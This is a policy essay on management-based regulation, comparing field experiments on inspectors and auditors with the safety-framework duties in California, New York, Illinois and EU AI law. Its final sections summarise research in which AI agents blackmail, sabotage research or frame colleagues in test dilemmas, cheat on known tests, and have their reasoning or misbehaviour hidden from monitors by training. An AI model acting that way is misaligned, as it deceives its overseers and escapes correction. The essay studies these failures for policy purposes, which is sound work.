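The EPA is changing the Risk Management Program again. In 2024 it added several requirements, and in February 2026 it proposed to rescind or weaken many of them (*Accidental Release Prevention Requirements*, 2026), including outside audits, analysis of safer technologies, sharing information with the public and a larger role for employees (Mills and Brogdon, *EPA Proposes Rollback of Chemical Accident Prevention Rules*, 2026). The EPA wants to reduce the burden on industry and bring the programme closer to OSHA's rule. By August the comment period had closed, and Spencer Fane expected a final rule later in the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026). The EPA had apparently not issued one by the start of December.

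The proposal continues a "regulatory tug-of-war" that has lasted almost a decade (Reilly, 2026, *EPA targets Biden-era chemical accident prevention regs*). These reversals make the programme even harder to evaluate. Plants have until May 2027 to meet most of the 2024 requirements, so the EPA may repeal the outside audits before anyone has data on whether they prevent accidents.

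## How much depends on inspectors and auditors?

Everyday injuries and pollution, unlike chemical disasters, are common enough for researchers to run experiments on inspectors and auditors. These experiments test the conditional view's prediction that a required process works better when outsiders check it.

### Workplaces chosen by lottery

Simply comparing inspected and uninspected workplaces is misleading, because inspectors often visit after an accident. From 1996 to 2006, California's safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect, which allows a fairer comparison.

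*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that Cal/OSHA had not chosen. All were single-site firms with at least ten employees. The researchers counted workers' compensation claims instead of using employers' injury logs, which often become more complete after an inspection.

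Inspected firms had 9.4 percent fewer injuries than the comparison firms, and their claims cost 26 percent less. The improvement seemed to last for at least the five years that the study followed them. There was no sign that inspections reduced employment, sales or firms' chances of survival.

The US Department of Labor rates the study's causal evidence as "moderate" because the researchers had to pick the comparison firms themselves. They didn't have the list from which Cal/OSHA drew its names, so they matched firms to the inspected ones on industry, region and size. Injuries had followed similar trends in the two groups before the inspections, which is reassuring, but Levine was slightly too generous when he told a congressional subcommittee that the team had analysed the inspections the way scientists analyse a clinical trial.

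The same researchers later studied a true lottery, in which federal OSHA randomly chose which of 13,251 especially dangerous workplaces to inspect between 2001 and 2010. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the foundation that funded the work, reports that being chosen reduced serious injuries by 3 percent over four years, or 4 percent at the workplaces inspectors visited. The result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). Each inspection cost OSHA about $3,400 and, if the effect is real, prevented about 0.8 serious injuries. That is roughly $4,250 per injury prevented, not counting what employers spent on improvements.

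The federal estimate may be too low. OSHA inspected about a quarter of the comparison workplaces within the next three years, and the trial used OSHA's injury data, in which fuller record-keeping can look like a rise in injuries. Even so, the estimate suggests that a typical inspection has a smaller effect than the California study implies.

Neither study shows that management systems prevent injuries. Cal/OSHA's inspectors enforced detailed rules on equipment as well as the duty to run a safety programme. Levine suggests that employers may have fixed violations, learned from the inspector or become more alert to hazards. Fixing a violation, such as a missing guard on a saw, can prevent injuries whether or not the employer has a written programme. The comparison firms had the same legal duties, so the Cal/OSHA study measures the effect of a visit rather than of the law. It also leaves out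 any improvements that firms made because they feared a visit.

### Enforcing a required process in Bangladesh

An experiment in Bangladesh comes closer to testing whether enforcement makes a required process work. Bangladeshi law requires factories to set up safety committees of workers and managers. *Multinational enforcement of labor law* (Boudreau, 2024) studied what happened when foreign clothing companies made their suppliers obey this law. Boudreau randomly selected 41 of 84 garment factories for enforcement.

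Those factories complied more fully with the law. VoxDev's *Multinational enforcement of labour laws* also reports small but statistically significant improvements in indicators of physical safety and of workers' awareness of safety. Wages, employment and productivity did not fall.

Only the well-managed factories improved. Workers in the badly managed ones became less satisfied with their jobs. Similarly, the chicken plants with the worst records did not respond significantly when FSIS began to name them. Outside enforcement apparently needs managers who can run the process, which is discouraging if the worst-run factories are also the most dangerous. The main safety results are indicators rather than injury counts, so it is unclear how much harm the committees prevented.

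### More inspections in Gujarat

Two experiments in the Indian state of Gujarat show that the number of checks matters less than what they reveal and what happens as a result. Researchers worked with the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, on both.

In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned 481 of 960 highly polluting plants to extra inspections, according to J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials. An early version of the study, by Duflo and colleagues, reported that these plants were more than twice as likely to be inspected and to be cited for breaking pollution standards. But *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) found that compliance rose only slightly, so the number of inspections and citations was a poor measure of improvement.

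The researchers blame poor targeting. The Board already sent inspectors to the plants it expected to be dirtiest. Some of these received ten visits a year, while half of all plants received fewer than one. The extra visits went to plants chosen at random, so they found fewer extreme violators. In the researchers' model, inspections that the Board assigned cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Cal/OSHA also chose employers at random, but only from dangerous industries, and it rarely visited most of them otherwise, so there may have been more for inspectors to find on each visit.

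### Better auditors in Gujarat

The other experiment changed who chose and paid the auditors. Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to commission an annual environmental audit. A private auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's air emissions and wastewater, recommends improvements and sends a report to the Board.

The scheme limited audit firms to three years in a row at the same plant, and the Board could withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed false reports. But plants chose and paid their own auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while the required sampling at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the samples.

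The Board did little with the reports. Manufacturers went to court to have the scheme abolished, partly on the grounds that the Board ignored their audits. In 2010 the state's High Court kept the scheme and ordered the Board to act on what the audits found, according to a teaching case by Pande (2016).

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned 473 plants to either the existing audit system or a reformed one for two years.

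| | Existing system (240 plants) | Reformed system (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees; in the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 depending on accuracy |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Independent engineers repeated 20% of the readings, unannounced |

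The researchers call these repeat readings "back-checks". Near the end, they also ran back-checks at some plants in the existing system, without warning the auditors, to see how accurate the reports there were.

Auditors under the existing system reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. Most of their readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. When independent engineers measured the same chimneys, 59 percent were over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

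Under the reformed system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants in the reformed one, so the difference didn't come only from recruiting more honest auditors.

The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reformed system, or 28 percent lower according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. The estimate partly depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They think those readings were genuine, because the plants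 had long records of violations.

### Three levels of checking

An outsider can check whether a document exists, whether people followed a procedure, or whether the procedure reduces the harm. The Gujarat audit was itself a required procedure, and the experiment assessed it in all three ways.

| What a regulator could check | Existing system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| *Document:* plants that filed an audit report in the second year | 64% | 70% |
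| *Procedure:* readings that falsely showed compliance | 29% | About 5% |
| *Result:* average pollution afterwards | – | 28% lower |

A regulator who only counted reports would have seen little difference between the two systems, and that difference could have been due to chance. The reports also looked alike, because both kinds followed a standard format and contained plausible numbers.

Somebody had to go back to the plant and repeat the measurement to find out whether the auditors had followed the procedure. Audits were suspiciously cheap, but that couldn't show which readings were false.

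Honest audits were not enough to make every plant meet the legal pollution limit. The researchers had to measure pollution at plants in both groups to learn whether the reformed audits worked. Average pollution had fallen, but the share of readings within the limit had barely changed, from 57 percent under the existing system to about 60 percent under the reformed one.

Each level takes more effort to check than the one before. A Cal/OSHA inspector can confirm in minutes that an employer has a written safety programme, and often inspectors checked nothing else. Watching a training session or interviewing workers takes longer. The inspector can't learn from one workplace whether the training prevents injuries, because that requires comparing many workplaces. Sometimes laboratory tests can show in advance that a measure works, as they can for heating juice. An inspector then only needs to confirm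 that the plant used the tested temperature and time.

### What shapes an auditor's findings

The largest study of auditors' behaviour covers factories that supply clothes, toys and electronics to multinational companies. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits by a single auditing company at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. The auditors looked for violations of labour and safety standards, such as child labour and blocked exits, and found an average of 6.5 per audit. Each factory had at least two audits, so the researchers could compare audits of the same factory.

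| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations reported |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
| The team included someone who had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The team was all female, instead of all male | About 6% more |
| The team was mixed, instead of all male | 7% more |

Better-trained auditors also reported more violations, though a team needed about seven extra training courses to report one more violation. More experienced auditors reported more too, but each additional year made less difference. A graduate degree made no detectable difference.

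We can't tell from these figures which audits were accurate, because nobody repeated the inspections. A returning auditor might report fewer problems because they are friendly with the managers, or because some problems are harder to notice in a familiar factory. The auditing company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, so it is less likely to have sent certain auditors to better factories.

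Who paid for the audit mattered much less here than the whole set of reforms did in Gujarat. A likely reason is that the buyer nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid usually couldn't shop around for a lenient auditor. The power to choose the auditor may therefore matter more than who pays, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

Coglianese is more critical of auditors in the carbon offset market. He and Cynthia Giles, a former EPA adviser, argue that auditors whom a company selects and pays can't vouch for its projects, partly because of unconscious bias, according to Bloomberg Law's *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets* (2025). They examined 95 projects that auditors had verified but other researchers had flagged for overstating their climate benefits, Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of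 carbon projects, study finds* (2025) reports. Because they deliberately picked known failures, their sample can't show how often auditors make such mistakes. Penalties for lying would not easily remove unconscious bias, but audit firms in Gujarat changed their reporting as soon as their incentives changed.

A bad audit can be worse than none if it persuades people that a dangerous place is safe. Short and colleagues describe a factory in Pakistan that auditors certified in 2012 under a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later a fire killed hundreds of people there, some trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows that violated the standard.

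### Whether strict checks discourage candour

Strict inspection, like the fear of lawsuits, can make a hazard analysis less candid, because each recommendation the team writes down gives an OSHA inspector something else to check. Suppose one team makes 40 recommendations and its plant is late with 5 of them, while a team at a similar plant makes 10 and the plant completes them all on time. An inspector who fines plants for late items will fine the first plant, whose team looked harder for hazards, and that team may write down fewer recommendations next time.

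Inspectors can reduce this risk by advising and negotiating before they punish. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (Carrigan and Harrington, 2015) contrasts this "accommodative" style with "legalistic" enforcement, which relies on strict penalties for breaking rules. Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid combines the two. Both the accommodative style and the pyramid require discretion, and Carrigan and Harrington warn that a regulator that can choose which firms to target is more exposed to pressure from interest groups.

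There is some evidence that audits lead firms to hide problems. *Hidden Harm* (2021), a report by Transparentem, which investigates clothing supply chains, found that workers at most of the sites it had recently investigated described how employers or recruiters covered up possible labour violations. Those sites may not be typical. In Short and colleagues' data, unannounced audits found only slightly more violations than announced ones, and the difference could be due to chance. Either last-minute cover-ups are less common than the investigations suggest, or factories are good at hiding problems even without warning.

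Enforcement can also lead firms to report more honestly if it penalizes concealment. In the late 1980s OSHA imposed multi-million-dollar fines on a few large plants for keeping poor injury records. Levine notes that reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants then more than doubled, almost certainly because the plants began to record injuries they had previously left out.

The Gujarat reforms similarly paid auditors for accuracy, whatever they found. The auditors could also take samples without relying on the plant's staff to admit anything. A hazard analysis, by contrast, depends on operators saying what they know about sticking valves and ignored alarms. None of these experiments measured whether strict checking made operators less frank, so the objection remains serious for hazard analysis, though it looks weaker for injuries and emissions.

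### Features linked to better results

Duflo and colleagues tested their reforms as a package because they thought most of the parts would be weak alone. An auditor could keep a higher fee without doing more sampling, or return some of it to the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would attract business even with back-checks. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of an honest audit.

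The experiment can't show how much each part of the reform contributed, but the timing suggests that pay mattered. When the bonus for accuracy began in the second year, reported pollution under the reformed system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the existing system. Something else could have changed at the same time, so this is weaker evidence than the main result.

Which plants cleaned up depended on the penalties they faced. The Board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where it found pollution above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit. The reduction came from the dirtiest plants. Plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report and changed little. This is why average pollution fell so much even though the share of readings within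 the limit hardly rose.

A later experiment in the Gujarati city of Surat shows that accurate measurement does more to reduce pollution when the readings have consequences. It began with 344 factories that already had continuous monitors for particulate emissions. A randomly chosen half joined a market for pollution permits, and the rest stayed under the old rules. J-PAL reports that factories in the market cut emissions by 20 to 30 percent relative to the others. Both groups had monitors, so the reduction came from putting a price on the measured emissions.

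Reforms like these can be inexpensive. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the audit reforms cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300. In 2015 Gujarat began using software to assign auditors to plants at random across the state.

A safety plan is harder to back-check than a chimney reading. In Gujarat an engineer could return about ten days after the auditor and repeat the reading. To back-check a hazard analysis, a second team would have to redo it, and if the teams disagreed, it might take an accident to show which was right. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative from the economist Rahman, in which whoever hires the monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could arrange for a plant to slip a known error into its maintenance records before an audit. That would test whether the auditor reads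 the records carefully, but not whether anyone could recognise a hazard that the plant had missed.

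## What AI laws require of developers' internal safety processes

The laws on the most capable AI models are largely management-based. California, New York and Illinois require a developer to study how its models could cause a disaster, write a plan to prevent one and follow that plan, but they let the developer decide how much risk is acceptable. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the European Union's AI Act with these state laws because those parts also require developers to assess and disclose how they manage risk.

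### What California developers must write and report

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the first of the three state laws, took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

These developers must write, publish and comply with a safety framework that covers the ten topics listed in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. They must describe how they decide that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, which safeguards they then apply, and how they review those safeguards before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house. Other topics include outside testing and the security of the model's weights (the numerical parameters a thief would need to run a copy). Developers must also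 consider whether a model could get around oversight while in use inside the company.

California's AI law resembles OSHA's process safety rule but is looser. It requires developers to describe their approach to testing but, unlike OSHA's rule, doesn't give them a list of methods to choose from.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by an unsupervised model, or a model escaping human control. These figures define which risks a developer's framework has to address, but they don't limit how much risk the developer can take. One developer could add safeguards once a model gives a novice any real help in making a biological weapon,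 while another could wait until a model can guide the novice through every step, and both would comply if they followed their own frameworks.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can publish this on the day of release, so the state has no time to object before then. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

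Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. But most kinds of incident count only if they cause harm. When hackers steal a model's weights, for example, the developer has to report it only if the theft leads to death or injury. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists this restriction among the bill's late amendments. The only kind of incident that counts without causing harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OSHA's rule, by contrast, requires chemical plants to investigate near misses too.

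### New York, Illinois and the European Union

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats most of the text of California's law and takes effect in January 2027. Developers must describe their practices "in detail" and report incidents within 72 hours. A large developer must also file a statement with a new state office before it develops or deploys a frontier model in New York. This requirement is less demanding than a licence because the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts.

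Both states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. New York will publish anonymous totals each year from 2028. The public won't be able to use these reports to compare AI developers, whereas residents could look up how much toxic waste a local factory released.

The Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect in January 2027, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* delays the framework duty until January 2028, when annual audits also begin.

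The EU's rules cover more models. They presume that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training uses more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold (DLA Piper, 2025). The developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

Developers can show that they comply through a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Those that sign it write a safety framework with their own criteria for acceptable risk, promise not to release a model that fails those criteria, and send the AI Office a report on each model, normally before release. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine their developers, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models*.

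| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written | Safety framework; report on each new model | Same, in more detail | Same as California; framework from 2028 | Model evaluations and risk assessments; a framework under the code |
| Followed | The developer's own framework | The developer's own framework | The developer's own framework, from 2028 | Duty to mitigate systemic risks |
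| Incidents reported | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | To the AI Office |
| Outside check | None required | None required | Annual audit from 2028 | Commission may evaluate models |
| Limit on risk | None | None | None | No fixed limit |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

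### Fines for breaking a promise

The three state laws are stricter than the Massachusetts pollution law, which lets a factory ignore its own plan. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, the Attorney General can sue a developer for breaking its own framework, failing to publish a required document, or failing to report an incident. New York's law is similar. Neither law sets a fine for causing a catastrophe, though New York's preserves victims' existing rights to sue.

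The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest developer the main duties cover. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee says amendments cut California's maximum from $10 million. New York's legislature also cut its maximum, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A developer that broke several promises could owe several fines, and a public lawsuit might cost it more than any of them. Still, a company racing to release a model could easily decide that a delay would cost more than the fine. The EU's maximum is much larger, at €600 million for a company with €20 billion in turnover.

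### How far a developer can rewrite its framework

A developer can also avoid a fine by changing the commitments in its framework. All three state laws allow this at any time if the developer publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The laws set no standard for the justification, don't forbid weakening the framework and don't require anyone to approve the change.

California's SB 53 lets a developer remove a commitment to pause training as long as it publishes and explains the change, as it must for any other material change. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed in its 2023 safety policy to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. A reasonable argument for doing so is that a developer that pauses alone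 may let less careful competitors overtake it.

Publication gives outsiders something to object to. In November 2026, nine months after Anthropic made the change, critics cited the decision in a public statement calling the company "not a safe AI company", The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*.

The laws may encourage developers to promise less. Under SB 53, a company that breaks a voluntary commitment now risks a fine as well as damage to its reputation, so its lawyers have a reason to remove any commitment it might not keep. There is no evidence that this was Anthropic's motive.

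### Auditors and embedded evaluators

The law firm Akerman argues that California and New York have no clear way to verify that a developer follows its framework. New York's legislature considered requiring outside audits but left them out of the final act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

Illinois will require each large developer to hire a technically competent auditor every year, under the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents, although the developer can require the auditor to read them on site and can restrict note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes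 any material deviations and assesses internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

These terms are better than those in Gujarat before the reforms. But the developer still chooses its auditor, who may hope for another contract next year, and nobody repeats a sample of the auditor's work, whereas engineers did so in the reformed Gujarat system.

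The Illinois audit also checks compliance rather than results. If a developer promises to run a certain test for dangerous capabilities and runs it properly, the auditor can report that it complied even if the test would miss the danger. A bill in the New York State Senate would go slightly further by having a verifier identify where a framework is too vague for anyone to assess compliance.

Anthropic and OpenAI have separately let outside evaluators into their companies. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given employee-like access to six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

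OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask the group to delay publication.

Evaluators with this much access could learn things that a compliance audit would miss, such as whether a safeguard stops the behaviour it is meant to stop. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the resident examiners inside large banks, but those examiners work for the government, and a bank can't stop admitting them. None of the three state laws requires a developer to host evaluators like these, so the companies could presumably end or narrow the arrangements after an embarrassing report.

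### The case for leaving details to developers

Coglianese and Crum, in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), argue that AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for regulators to rely mainly on fixed rules. They compare fixed rules to guardrails, which help only where the road is already known, and management duties to a leash, which leaves room to explore but needs someone to hold it. For example, a rule could ban software from using race as a variable, but the software might still discriminate by using postcodes that correlate with race. A developer with a duty to look for discrimination would have to consider postcodes as well as race.

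Coglianese and Crum cite Bennear's study of pollution planning and Minor and Parrett's study of juice regulation as evidence that management-based duties can reduce risk. Both studies found improvements, but the factories' releases were already public, and the juice rule included a performance standard. The state AI laws have no close equivalent of either. Coglianese and Crum warn that firms may only "go through the motions" without continuing oversight, and say that some form of auditing is necessary. They would also allow narrow prescriptive rules for well-understood dangers, and even regulatory approval of a firm's safety plan for kinds of systems that have caused trouble before.

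The argument that AI has too many different uses for detailed rules applies less well to the state laws than to AI in general. Self-driving cars and hiring software have little in common, but SB 53 covers a small group of companies that build similar models, and it lists the catastrophes they must consider. The speed of change in AI is a better reason to avoid detailed rules for these companies.

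In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend starting with broad principles, such as a duty to reduce risk to an acceptable level, and adding detailed rules as knowledge improves. When they wrote, there was no established best practice for testing models for dangerous capabilities, and experts disagreed about which safeguards were adequate. A detailed rule could have forced every developer to use a bad test. They favour more detail where knowledge is better. Governments could already specify what developers must disclose, and security experts could write fairly specific rules for protecting model weights.

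In the meantime, they want regulators to supervise developers closely, because they assume that developers' incentives conflict with the public interest. Regulators would have the power to investigate and correct bad practices, and might work permanently in developers' offices. Developers might also have to submit a safety case before deploying a new model, much as North Sea oil operators do for their platforms.

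The state laws follow this advice in leaving the details to developers, but they don't require the remaining risk to be acceptable or explicitly let any official reject a framework as too weak. EU law comes closer because it requires developers to mitigate systemic risks and allows the Commission to intervene.

### Calls for limits or prior approval

Critics of this approach object that a company shouldn't choose how much risk everyone else bears. They also point out that a fine comes too late if a model has already helped kill thousands of people. This is a strong argument for requiring permission before release, as governments do for new medicines.

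Legislators have come close to limiting the risk that a released model may pose. California's SB 1047 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it a stricter version of SB 53. The RAISE Act contained a similar ban when New York's legislature first passed it in 2025, but the final version does not. California, New York and Illinois now share a regulatory approach, which OpenAI has endorsed as the basis for a de facto national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

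Some heads of AI companies now want governments or the industry to go further. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that governments should be able to block risky training. The same month, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each one only after showing adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that this measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Developers haven't agreed on a measure that tracks the danger, which any such limit would need.

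Prior approval requires officials who can recognise a bad safety plan, though it doesn't require reducing safety to a single number. Comparisons of offshore oil rules didn't find safety cases clearly better than the American approach, so there isn't good evidence that prior approval prevents more disasters.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a bill introduced in May 2026, would require the state's new AI office to set minimum standards for developers' frameworks by July 2028 and review them every year. The standards would have to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk", but the office would not have to choose a single numerical limit. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules for them. If they are right, officials' limited expertise is a reason to avoid detailed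 rules, but it is a weak reason not to review developers' frameworks at all.

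## Does the record carry over to AI safety procedures?

A regulator who reviews a developer's safety framework can protect the public only if the procedures in it work. Earlier mandates worked best where firms had a proven control and outsiders could measure the result. AI developers have few proven controls against catastrophe, and it is hard to measure how well their controls work. In some respects, though, researchers can study an AI model more easily than a refinery.

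### How AI compares with juice, chicken and chemicals

| | Juice | Raw chicken | Chemical plants | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proven procedure | Treatment that cuts a pathogen 100,000-fold | Chilling and rinsing, which remove some bacteria | Engineering codes for the parts, less for the whole plant | Some for security, few for model behaviour |
| Measurable results | Surviving bacteria, illnesses | *Salmonella* tests | Leaks and releases | Test scores and incidents, both unreliable |
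| Variety among firms | Wide | Moderate | Very wide | A few similar developers, countless uses |
| Speed of change | Slow | Slow | Moderate | New models every few months |
| Worst harm | Outbreaks | Outbreaks | Rare explosions and releases | Catastrophes with no track record |

The biggest weakness in the case for AI process mandates is the lack of a proven procedure. Heating juice kills pathogens, but nobody has a comparable way to stop a model from deceiving its developer or acting without permission. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the industry had not solved alignment (getting models to behave as intended) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. Security is closer to the juice case because engineers know a good deal about protecting stored data. A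 duty to guard model weights therefore has a firmer basis than a duty to test for deception.

Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Regulating Multifunctionality* that performance standards and liability suit general-purpose AI badly because regulators would struggle to monitor and enforce them. That leaves management-based regulation as the practical option. But chicken plants improved most when outsiders could see their results, and the pressure this created seemed to make their plans useful. If regulators choose management-based rules for AI because they can't see results, the rules will lack that pressure.

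AI does have an advantage over chemical plants here, because a developer can copy a model and put the copies through the same simulated emergency thousands of times.

Variety is only a limited reason for process mandates, since few companies build these models and a regulator could get to know each company well. Most of the variety is in how people use the models. Coglianese and Crum compare a general-purpose model to a Swiss army knife, whose maker can't foresee every use. That unpredictability is a reason not to write a rule for each use, but it also limits what a developer's own hazard analysis can find.

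Rapid change in AI favours process mandates over detailed rules, but it also makes evidence go out of date quickly. A safeguard that works on one model may fail on its successor, whereas heat will still kill the same bacteria next year. In November 2026, a researcher who writes as peralice published a post about models that often keep cheating on a task even when it is obviously a test. Four days later, Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less when told that it was in a test.

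The worst harm is too rare for anyone to judge these mandates by counting catastrophes, but its severity is still an argument for them. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year (invented figures). The expected loss is $100 million a year, so a procedure that cuts the risk by only 2 percent is worth $2 million a year. A government could reasonably require such a procedure, but it could not tell from the disaster record if the procedure actually had no effect.

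### Training that improves a test score

Developers run experiments on their safety procedures, and some of the results are encouraging. The most detailed are in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's study of how to stop its models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In these tests a model works as an agent with a goal, which it can pursue by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a colleague.

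The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI resisted the temptation. The share of tests in which it misbehaved fell only from 22 to 15 percent. Adding careful ethical reasoning to the training examples reduced the share to about 3 percent, and a larger set of examples reduced it to about 1 percent.

Training on cases that resembled the first test reduced misbehaviour on that test by more than 90 percent, but it did not improve results on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues call the method risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without substantially reducing it. A developer could report only the first test and its claim of a 90 percent reduction would be true.

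Other training carried over better. One set of examples showed an AI advising a user who faced an ethical dilemma. Training on these examples matched the best result on the original test with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on the wider audit. In a different experiment, training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should behave, cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. In further experiments, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later training.

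Results from an outside benchmark fit this account. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on test-like dilemmas and used the broader methods from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards. *AM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for misbehaviour by AI agents, found that Sonnet 4.6 behaved well and reasoned fully about the situation in 99.5 percent of scenarios, compared with 85.4 percent for Sonnet 4.5. The newer model differed in many other ways, so the training methods may explain only part of the improvement.

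Small details of a procedure can determine whether it works. Claude produced the advice examples by drafting each answer and then rewriting it to fit the constitution more closely. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate after training was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent. Two developers could both keep a promise to "train models on ethical advice" and get very different results.

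It is also unclear whether the method would work elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues warn that other companies' models may respond differently, and they don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where its training rewards cheating. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) gives some reason for caution. Its researchers trained a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, on three versions of a constitution. They found no egregious misbehaviour on a broad set of questions, but the share of answers they classed as subtly misaligned rose from 1 percent to between 15 and 40.5 percent. Some of those answers were merely politically sensitive, so the rise may overstate the problem.

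Improving a chosen benchmark has become fairly easy. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude found training fixes that improved the target benchmarks for all ten kinds of failure it worked on, including deception and violations of privacy. A law that required developers to raise such scores could therefore raise them quickly, but people would be safer only to the extent that the improvement extended beyond the benchmark. Anthropic describes measuring the success of alignment research as "enormously challenging".

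### Procedures that hide warning signs

Some procedures may be worse than none, because they remove the evidence of a problem without fixing it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives an example from Google's own training, a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning as well.

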